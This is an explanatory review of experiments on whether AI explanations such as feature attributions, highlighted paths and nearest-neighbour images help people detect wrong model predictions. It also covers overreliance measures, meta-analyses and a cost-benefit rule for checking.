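# Explanation designs that help people detect wrong model predictions

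## What counts as helping someone catch a wrong prediction

Explainable AI research tries to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular answer. Developers use its methods to debug models. Another common use is oversight, in the hope that a doctor or loan officer who sees the reasons behind a recommendation will more easily notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in many controlled experiments, and explanations mostly have not helped people notice errors, although a minority of designs have done better.

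In this literature, a prediction is the answer a model gives for one input, such as the species of the bird in a photograph, the sentiment of a beer review, or whether a loan applicant will repay. Many models also give a confidence score, a percentage that should track how likely the answer is to be right. An explanation is anything else the system displays to account for the answer. The most studied kind is the feature attribution, which scores or highlights the parts of the input (pixels, words, columns of a table) that most influenced the prediction.

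An attribution for an image is usually a heatmap. To make theirs, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, blacked out a square of 20 by 20 pixels, ran the model again, and measured how much its score for its original answer changed. They then shifted the square by ten pixels and repeated this until they had covered the image. They added up the changes to give each pixel a score, and overlaid the scores on the original image as colours.

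For text, an attribution appears as highlighted words. A widely used method called LIME repeatedly deletes random words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The words with the largest weights are highlighted. Suppose a model predicts that the review "A gorgeous amber pour, and then it tastes of wet cardboard" is positive. LIME might highlight "gorgeous". The highlight shows which word influenced the model, but the reader still has to read the review to judge whether it is positive.

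### The accept/reject task

The simplest test of error detection is an accept/reject task, in which a person sees an input, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation, then says whether the prediction is right. Many experiments instead show people the model's answer and ask for their own. If there are only two possible answers, the tasks are equivalent, because rejecting one means choosing the other. But if there are eight, as in some visual puzzles, a person may correctly reject the model's answer and still choose another wrong one, so counting only correct answers understates how many errors people noticed.

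Overreliance means accepting a prediction that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. The direct measure of error detection is the share of wrong predictions that people reject. Many experiments instead report overall accuracy, which combines both kinds of mistake. The invented numbers below, for 100 predictions of which 80 are right, show how misleading that can be.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
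|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Right predictions rejected: underreliance | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | 12 | 7 |
| Wrong predictions accepted: overreliance | 8 | 13 |
| All predictions accepted | 72 | 85 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 79 |
| Rejection rate on wrong predictions | 60% | 35% |

With this explanation, people caught five fewer of the model's 20 errors, but their accuracy rose by three points, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would count the explanation a success. Accuracy rose because people agreed with the model more often, 85 times instead of 72, and the model is usually right. Overall accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*, where *p* is the share of predictions that are right, *a* the share of right predictions that people accept, and *r* the share of wrong predictions that they reject. Overall accuracy is a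 poorer measure of error detection when the model is better, because a one-point rise in *a* offsets a four-point fall in *r* when *p* is 0.8 and a nineteen-point fall when *p* is 0.95.

Experimenters need to measure both how often people reject wrong predictions and how often they accept right ones, because someone who rejects every prediction will reject all the wrong ones. Having both rates lets experimenters separate sensitivity (how well people tell right from wrong predictions) from response bias (how inclined they are to reject any prediction).

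A further standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The people in the table don't meet it, because they would have scored 80 by accepting every prediction. But this standard applies to the joint performance of the person and the AI, so they can meet it even if the explanation contributed nothing.

Real experiments have produced patterns similar to the one in the table. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications with various kinds of AI help. Feature attributions did not improve their accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change in an application for the model to reverse its answer, improved accuracy and also increased reliance on the model when it was right. Relying more on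 correct predictions is useful, but it is different from catching wrong ones.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people predictions from the language model GPT-4o about students' grades or strangers' incomes, with or without a written justification. The justifications did not change people's accuracy, but people followed the model more often when they saw a neutrally worded justification than when they saw the prediction alone. In an exploratory breakdown, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

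### Why positive results are a minority

The evidence for explanations looked stronger before 2020, because experiments on medical diagnosis, fake reviews and trivia questions had found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight such studies and found that in every one the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one study of deceptive reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that gets people to agree with it will raise their score.

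Their own experiment was designed so that people could not improve their accuracy just by copying the AI. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. That accuracy was 84% on the sentiment of both beer and book reviews, and 65% on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the reviews, they paid extra for scores above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a sentence or two of justification written by a person for the LSAT questions.

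When workers saw only the AI's answer and confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for unaided people. Even without explanations, then, they reached complementary performance, meaning higher accuracy than either the AI or people alone. When LIME also highlighted evidence for the predicted sentiment, they judged 88% correctly. Explanations gave no significant benefit on book reviews or LSAT questions either, and neither did a version that also highlighted evidence for the other sentiment when the AI's confidence was low. Results did not differ significantly when a researcher chose the highlights instead of LIME, which is evidence against the idea that the explanations failed only because they were poor.

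Although the averages were flat, explaining the AI's answer on beer reviews and the LSAT helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, the explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. A possible reason, according to Bansal and colleagues, is that most people could see most of those mistakes for themselves, so workers may have learned to discount the AI.

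This partly explains why gains are scarce. An attribution method highlights words from the review whether the prediction is right or wrong, so the reader sees apparent support for the answer either way. To catch the error, the reader needs some independent understanding of the case, which highlights don't provide.

People may also benefit less from explanations than they could. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses the sentiment data and an earlier study of deceptive text, and estimates that using explanations effectively could improve accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions in the deception task, so explanations sometimes improve even overall accuracy.

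### What the meta-analyses add

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to pool the results of many experiments. It found no effect of explanations on people's performance compared with showing the AI's prediction alone.

A later and much larger meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 74 papers containing 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. It reports each effect as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to either result,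 and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might "de-emphasize this line of inquiry".

The outcome did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the set used the same interface for three tasks, and two of them show the contrast. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to distrust the AI, which fits the book review results.

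Their null result for explanations is limited evidence about error detection. It concerns overall performance, which can stay flat while people catch more errors or fewer. It also averages over every kind of explanation in the 74 papers. Judging by the field in general, most of these were probably not designed to help people check predictions. A few designs could still work even if the average effect is near zero.

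Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers because they suspected that participants rarely had a chance to find out when the AI was unreliable. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each case. Explanations without this feedback were associated with clearly worse performance than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.31). Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (*g* = 0.3), but that estimate is based on only 24 effects, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment in the set varied feedback while holding everything else fixed. Feedback is not sufficient, since the workers in the beer-review experiment and the participants of Marusich and colleagues received it after every item and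 explanations still brought them no overall gain.

The newest synthesis covers only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and code the studies, collecting 1,955 effects from 420 papers. As in earlier work, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002). However, the analysis is exploratory and doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, and people can also improve on their unaided performance by agreeing more often with a strong model.

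### When the AI is wrong: a 2026 test

Cohen and colleagues measured how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong. In their first experiment, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, answering each one unaided, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a heatmap or a written explanation from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after students saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, students were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. The researchers did no power calculation beforehand, and with 27 people they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

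A second experiment split 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave them similar puzzles. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16% of the AI's errors, and those who saw the AI's probabilities for each possible answer corrected 38%, but the differences among the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

The results were different on the LSAT. Eighty students, again 20 to a group, answered ten questions on which the AI was wrong four times. Students who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors. Those who also saw reasoning written by ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5%, and they agreed with its right answers 89% of the time, against 63% for the answer-only group. A simple increase in agreement cannot produce both changes. The groups are small, and the paper reports an identical test statistic for error correction and for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably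 a mistake. Students who saw the reasoning still left over half of the errors uncorrected. Even so, this looks like a real case of an explanation helping people catch mistakes. The explanation was prose reasoning about a verbal argument, where a reader can check each step against the question.

Other designs with measured gains also give the user something to compare. Nearest-neighbour explanations show the labelled training examples that the model finds most similar to the input. For images, correspondence explanations add boxes that mark which patch of the input matches which patch of each example. Selective explanations keep, or visually emphasise, only the reasons that the user will probably consider relevant. When an answer comes from a document, the system can highlight or quote the passage it is based on. Evidence-only assistance shows only search results and quotations, without the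 AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. Two-sided designs give an argument for each competing answer. Interactive designs break the model's reasoning into steps that the user can go through one at a time or change.

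## Comparing the cost of checking an explanation with the cost of doing the task

Before choosing among these designs, a designer has to find out whether checking an explanation would take users much less effort than doing the task themselves. If it wouldn't, users have little reason to read the explanation, and often they don't. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues ran an online study of an AI adviser that explained its suggestions, and were surprised to find that people often spent hardly any time on the explanations (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025).

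One possible reason is mental habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, proposed that people rarely think analytically about each AI recommendation and instead develop rules of thumb about when to follow the AI. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. Someone who receives a prediction can rely on it, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check it. Each option has drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes, and benefits, such as pay or the satisfaction of being right. People tend towards the option that seems to offer the best balance, often without consciously weighing them.

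On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that most earlier experiments used explanations that didn't. For example, reading an AI's justification for its answer to a reading-comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage, and adding up its calorie estimates for each ingredient in a photographed meal is about as hard as guessing the total. Time pressure makes any check harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for feature attributions on individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

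### A rule for when checking pays

The paper contains no formula for this comparison, but a simple one follows from the account. As before, let *p* be the share of predictions that are right. Let *s* be the time it takes to do the task alone, and *v* the time it takes to check a prediction using the explanation. Suppose for now that the check never errs and that people doing the task alone always get it right. People check every prediction, accept the ones that pass and redo the rest. Checking takes *v* for every case, and redoing takes another *s* for a share 1 − *p* of cases, so the average time per case is *v* + (1 − *p*)*s*. Doing the task alone takes *s* per case, so checking is faster when *v* + (1 − *p*)*s* < *s*, which simplifies to *v* < *ps*.

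Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the task takes 60 seconds and a check takes 10. A person who checks every answer and redoes the task when the AI is wrong spends an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds per case instead of 60. Checking is faster than doing every task from scratch as long as each check takes less than 48 seconds. But for the beer reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the only way to check the AI's answer was to read the review, which was the whole task. Checking therefore took at least as long as doing the task, so it could not save time however accurate the AI was.

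People can also accept the AI's answer without checking it, which takes almost no time. Let *L* be the loss from accepting a wrong prediction, expressed in seconds of work. Accepting without checking then loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so checking is better when *L* > *s* + *v*/(1 − *p*). With the numbers above, checking is worthwhile if *L* is more than 110 seconds. If the AI is right 95% of the time, *L* has to be more than 260 seconds. As the AI becomes more accurate, checking becomes more attractive compared with doing the task, but less attractive compared with accepting the answer unchecked.

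Real checks are fallible, so the share of right predictions that people accept (*a*) and the share of wrong predictions that they reject (*r*) are both below 1. People redo some cases unnecessarily, and the average time per case is *v* + [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]*s*. They also accept a wrong prediction in a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of all cases. The table uses the same numbers as before, with *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7 for the fallible check, and counts each accepted error as ten lost minutes.

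| Strategy | Seconds per case | Errors accepted per 100 cases | Seconds per case including the cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the AI | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Do every task alone | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Reliable check, redo failures | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Fallible check, redo failures | 23 | 6 | 59 |

The fallible check takes only a second longer than the reliable one, but the six errors it misses cancel almost all the saving over doing the task alone. Someone who looked at each explanation for ten seconds and accepted everything would be faster than either kind of checker but would catch no errors. A designer who times users in a pilot study therefore also needs to measure *a* and *r*.

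### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 online workers. Each worker saw mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. A person choosing at random would agree with a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a task with two answers, so frequent agreement with wrong suggestions is clearer evidence of overreliance.

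The mazes were easy (a 10 × 10 grid), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). The explanation was the path from the start to the suggested exit, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of moves such as "left, up, right". Workers practised first alone and then with the AI. After each practice maze they learned whether they had been right, but they got no feedback during the test.

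In the first experiment, half of the 340 workers saw only the suggested exit and the other half also saw the highlighted path. Without the path, overreliance was much higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path reduced overreliance and raised overall accuracy on hard mazes, but it made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes and no clear difference on medium ones. Greater suspicion alone could hardly have raised accuracy, because the AI was right four times out of five and suspicious people would have rejected many correct suggestions.

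The second experiment presented the same information in a form that was harder to use. Another 170 workers got the written list of moves, and the researchers compared them with workers from the first experiment who had seen the highlighted path. Overreliance was higher with the written path on both medium and hard mazes. In an exploratory analysis, the written path was no better than no explanation.

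The third experiment, also exploratory, made the AI's mistakes more obvious. Paths to wrong exits always crossed a wall. The highlighting stopped at that wall for 16 workers and continued beyond it in blue for another 15. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong suggestion, but with 15 people and only about three wrong suggestions each, the true acceptance rate could be somewhat above zero.

In the fourth experiment, 114 workers did hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when the bonus was larger, and the highlighted path again reduced overreliance.

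| Experiment | Maze | Comparison | Difference in overreliance (log-odds) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium and easy | Medium minus easy, no path | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| 1 | Easy | No path minus highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Medium | No path minus highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Hard | No path minus highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
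| 2 | Medium | Written path minus highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Hard | Written path minus highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 3 | Hard | No path minus path that stops at the wall | 3.34 | 1.31 to 5.36 |
| 3 | Hard | Highlighted path minus path that stops at the wall | 1.48 | −0.49 to 3.60 |
| 4 | Hard | One-cent bonus minus 50-cent bonus | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | Hard | No path minus highlighted path | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

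The estimates appear to be in log-odds, although the paper does not label the units. If so, 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were nearly six times higher without the path. For example, overreliance might be 70% without the path and 29% with it. The table leaves out the blue path because the size of its estimates, around 40, is not meaningful. A statistical model produces such estimates when one group never makes the mistake.

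The fifth experiment measured how much people would pay for an explanation. After working with the AI, 76 workers chose five times between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving one with the path as well, for fewer. The first offer for solving with the path was 50 credits. The next was 25 if the worker accepted and 75 if the worker refused. The gap between the final offer and 100 credits was the worker's price for the explanation. Workers valued the highlighted path 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (interval 5 to 29). On medium mazes, they valued it 19 credits more than the written path (10 to 28), a difference worth about two cents.

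These prices are consistent with the account, but they don't measure whether people detect wrong predictions. People were willing to pay for the highlighted path on medium mazes, even though the first experiment had found no clear reduction in overreliance on those mazes. They may have just wanted to finish sooner.

The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is also weaker than it looks. The highlighted path had a clear effect on hard mazes and an unclear one on medium mazes, but the intervals overlap widely, and the paper reports no direct test of whether the two effects differ. In the second and third experiments, the researchers recruited the new groups after the comparison groups, so they did not randomly assign people to the old or new explanations. The path's effect on hard mazes is the best supported result, because the fourth experiment repeated it with new people.

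Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried a more realistic task in two registered experiments. People answered questions about Wikipedia text, which was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one, and some participants saw the AI's answer highlighted. The effects looked small, and the researchers stopped both experiments early. They suspect that even five paragraphs were too easy, because people can skim for key words. In one group that had the hard version and no highlights, at least 17 of 57 participants described skimming, scanning or searching. This interpretation fits the cost-benefit account, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

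### Why a path through a maze is unusually easy to check

A path through a maze proves that an exit is correct if it starts in the right place, ends at that exit and crosses no walls. A person can check this without exploring the rest of the maze. Only one exit is correct, so any path to another exit has to cross a wall. The simulated AI also never gave a faulty path to the correct exit, so its suggestion was wrong exactly when the path crossed a wall.

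In a larger maze, *s* grows because a person working alone has many more dead ends to explore, but *v* stays low because someone with a highlighted path only has to follow one line. They can still miss the crossing, which is probably why plain highlighting did not eliminate overreliance on hard mazes.

Most explanations of real models lack this property. A highlighted word in a review doesn't visibly break a rule when the model has misread the review. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used ideal explanations, and that highlights of influential words or image patches give incomplete information about a model's behaviour. They leave open whether their results extend to such explanations, to high-stakes decisions or to tasks without a definite answer. The maze experiments are good evidence that people use an easy and decisive check when they have one, but they don't show how to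 find such a check for other tasks.

The blue path also requires software that can detect the illegal step before colouring the path after the wall, and such software could reject the suggestion without asking anyone. The zero overreliance in that group shows that people will reject an answer when its error is obvious, but designers will seldom be able to mark the error for them.

### Making people work harder for the explanation

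The opposite approach is to make relying on the AI take more time or effort. Researchers call interface features that do this cognitive forcing functions. One example is making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the features also reduced reliance on correct predictions.

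De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tried to combine forcing with explanation by giving people partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning for the user to complete. They tested these on 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected text. The partial explanations reduced overreliance. This is surprising at first on the cost-benefit account, at least for the shortest-path task, because a complete route is easy to compare with an alternative, and removing part of it makes checking harder. But a gap in the reasoning may also make relying on the AI take more effort, which is how Vasconcelos and colleagues think forcing functions work.

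In the workshop paper *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) looks back on the experiments and writes that people engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI. The benefit also depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, as Buçinca and colleagues had found. Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, found no evidence in the hard mazes that this trait changed the effect of the highlighted path. Perhaps following a line is so easy that people don't need to especially enjoy effortful thinking to do it.

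### When more effort would not settle the answer

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that highlighted words were least useful on the hardest texts, contrary to the idea that explanations help most on hard tasks. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each biography's subject was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and about half also saw LIME highlights of the words that counted most for and against it. Each participant judged 19 biographies with the model's help, and the model had misclassified five of them.

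The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI. If *m* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is 1 − (*m* − 0.2)/0.8. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. In one easy case, the model called a woman a professor, although she had a degree in elementary education and had begun her career at an elementary school. The percentages below, converted from the published regression coefficients, show how often people chose the model's wrong answer.

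| Difficulty | Without AI | With the prediction | With the prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (score below 0.25) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (0.25 to 0.5) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (above 0.5) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Highlights removed about half of the extra agreement caused by the wrong prediction on easy biographies, and none of it on hard ones. The effect of highlights varied with difficulty to a statistically significant degree (*p* = 0.039), but the two AI groups did not differ significantly within any of the three difficulty bands. Only three biographies were easy and three were hard, so one unusual text could have a large effect on these results.

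The two experiments made their tasks hard in different ways. A larger maze takes longer to solve, but anyone who keeps at it will find the exit. Zhang and colleagues held the effort roughly constant and varied how many answers seemed plausible. One of the hard biographies described a woman with a psychology degree and a doctorate in organisational behaviour who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The model predicted "professor", but the dataset's label was "psychologist". Rereading the text or seeing the word "professor" highlighted won't settle which label is right.

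In terms of the rule, a larger maze raises *s*, the time needed to do the task alone, but leaves the check about as quick and reliable as before. A more ambiguous biography hardly changes *s* but lowers *r*, the share of wrong predictions that people reject, because they have no firm answer of their own to compare with the model's. Checking a highlighted biography also means reading it, so *v*, the time needed to check, was never much smaller than *s*. The results are therefore compatible, and medical images may be closer to the biographies than to the mazes. Zhang and colleagues note that the images are equally complex, but the diagnosis is clearer in some than in others. Zhang's doctoral thesis, based on several experiments with simple tasks, also concludes that people overrely most on challenging decisions and that common feature attributions do not effectively prevent this.

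The cost-benefit account explains the results for the easy biographies less well. Highlights saved readers almost no work there, so they should have made no difference, as on the easy mazes, but they did. Zhang and colleagues had not expected an effect either. Readers may have been accepting some predictions after barely glancing at the text, and the highlights drew their attention to a word that plainly contradicted the prediction or was a silly reason for it. This would resemble the book review results in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such highlights where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

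A designer can find out why a task is hard by asking a few people to solve sample cases without AI or a time limit. If they eventually agree on the right answers, the task is hard because it is laborious, and an explanation that shortens the work may help them catch errors. If they still disagree, they lack knowledge or evidence, and an explanation can help only if it supplies some of what is missing. For medical decisions, Zhang and colleagues point to systems that support a recommendation with references to the medical literature, which clinicians also use to check a colleague's suggestion.

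## Showing similar labelled images

A nearest-neighbour explanation gives people some of the knowledge they lack. Someone who has never heard of a lorikeet can compare the bird in a photograph with similar training images labelled "lorikeet".

### How the software picks the images

An image classifier is usually a neural network that processes an image in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the final layer produces a score for each class. The final layer's input is a feature vector, which describes the image in terms that help the network tell classes apart. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this vector can have 2,048 numbers. Two photographs of the same species from different angles may have very different pixels but similar vectors.

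To prepare the explanations, a developer runs every labelled training image through the network and stores the resulting vector. When a new image arrives, the software computes its vector and measures the distance to each stored one, usually the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two vectors. It displays the closest images, usually three to five. The software can search the whole training set, but most studies with images have searched only the predicted class.

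Suppose a model labels a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet". A heatmap will probably highlight the bird, as it would if the label were right. The nearest neighbours will be lorikeets, with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacks. A viewer can see the mismatch without knowing either species. The neighbours' labels also don't depend on the prediction, so they are just as reliable when it is wrong.

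### Neighbours compared with heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared the two kinds of explanation in an accept/reject task with 320 online participants. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the model's prediction and its confidence. For each collection, one group saw only these, and another also saw the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class.

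The remaining groups saw heatmaps. Some heatmaps came from GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, feature attribution methods that highlight the regions most important to the prediction. Others, used as a control, came from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. Each group had 30 to 35 people.

Each person judged 30 photographs from a pool. The model had classified a third of the pool correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial images, whose pixels the researchers had changed slightly to make the model fail. The model was wrong about two times in three, so a person who rejected every prediction would have scored about 67%.

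On ImageNet, people shown nearest neighbours judged 76.1% of photographs correctly, compared with 72.4% with confidence alone and 72.1% to 73.9% with heatmaps. They did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or the control heatmap, but the paper reports no significant advantage over confidence alone. On dogs, people shown neighbours scored 57.2%, significantly worse than the 61.7% with confidence alone. These figures exclude adversarial photographs.

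| What people saw besides the prediction | ImageNet: right predictions accepted | ImageNet: wrong predictions rejected | Dogs: right predictions accepted | Dogs: wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Confidence and control heatmap | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
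| Confidence and three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, the neighbours group did best on both measures, but it rejected only 2.5 percentage points more of the wrong predictions than the confidence group. Each group judged only roughly 300 wrong predictions, so the difference could be due to chance. On adversarial ImageNet photographs, the neighbours group rejected 75% of the wrong predictions, about four points more than the confidence group. The gain on natural photographs came mainly from mistakes the model made with confidence below 30%. The neighbours group rejected 89% of these, compared with 79% for the confidence group.

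The experiment may understate the value of examples, because all groups saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random photographs of it before every question. The comparison therefore measures only the benefit of choosing similar examples and placing them beside the input.

Showing similar labelled images made people worse at catching errors when the task was to identify dog breeds. When the model predicted the wrong breed, the images often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the right one, and most participants were not dog experts.

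Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also estimated how accurate each group would have been if the natural photographs had come in their original proportions. On dogs, people shown neighbours had the highest estimated accuracy, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a program that accepts every prediction above a fixed confidence threshold. But they had rejected fewer wrong predictions than people shown only confidence. Photographs that the model classifies correctly with high confidence make up about 71% of the original mix, and people shown neighbours accepted 97% of those predictions, compared with 87% for people shown only confidence. So the explanation improved estimated accuracy by increasing agreement with the model, as in the invented example at the start of the report.

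Neighbours also did better than GradCAM in a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who used neighbours scored 76.7% on ImageNet, and the five who used GradCAM scored 68.0%.

Developers often evaluate heatmaps without users, by checking how well the highlighted area matches a box drawn around the object. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen compared three such scores with people's accuracy on the same photographs. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. For GradCAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both collections, they were close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.07. This analysis covered only photographs the model had classified correctly, so it doesn't directly test error detection. But the weak correlations make sense, because a heatmap can cover a dog perfectly without helping anyone identify its breed.

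### Which classes the examples should come from

A search within the predicted class returns the images in that class that look most like the input. If the prediction is wrong, these are the most misleading examples in the class. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an earlier experiment on bird species, people who saw only similar images from the predicted species accepted 81.5% of wrong predictions.

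Their alternative, probable-class nearest neighbours, takes one example from each of the classes the model ranks as most likely. If the model labels a bird "Caspian tern", the viewer sees the most similar photograph of a Caspian tern and of each of four other likely species. The viewer then judges which of the five species the bird looks most like, rather than only whether it looks like a Caspian tern.

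The right species is usually among the five. One of their networks ranked it first for 85.9% of test photographs and in the top five for 97.5%. So when the network's first choice was wrong, the right species was among its next four about 82% of the time.

Sixty volunteers without specialist knowledge of birds each judged 30 predictions, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong, and saw five example photographs with each one. For 33 volunteers, all five photographs came from the predicted species, and for the other 27, they came from the five most likely species.

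| | Five examples from the predicted species | One example from each of five likely species |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| All predictions judged correctly | 54.55% | 64.58% |

The rejection rate on wrong predictions more than doubled, but so did the share of right predictions that people rejected, from 9% to 20%. Some of the gain therefore came from greater suspicion. A standard calculation from signal detection theory suggests that the second group would have rejected roughly 40% of the wrong predictions if it had been more inclined to reject but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. It rejected 49%, so seeing other species seems to have improved people's judgement too.

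The errors in this experiment were also unusually hard to catch, because they were the ones that remained after an automatic comparison of images. A second network had already compared each photograph with examples from the most likely species and used the results to re-rank the model's answers, which raised the model's accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%.

With a model that accurate, showing examples from five species could still lower overall accuracy in practice. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates when only 11.4% were wrong, they would judge 83% correctly with examples from the predicted species and 76% with examples from five species. They would judge 88.6% correctly by accepting every prediction. For every 100 predictions, the five-species design would catch about three more errors than the predicted-species design and reject about ten more right answers. It would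 be worthwhile only if missing an error were more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right answer. People may behave differently when errors are rarer, though. The experiment also had no group without examples, so it can't show whether either design is better than none.

Another option is to show typical members of the predicted class instead of those closest to the input. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, built a prototype for each class by taking the median value of each pixel across its training images. They chose the training images that differed least from this prototype in the regions most important to the model. These examples were further from the input than ordinary nearest neighbours but closer to the prototype.

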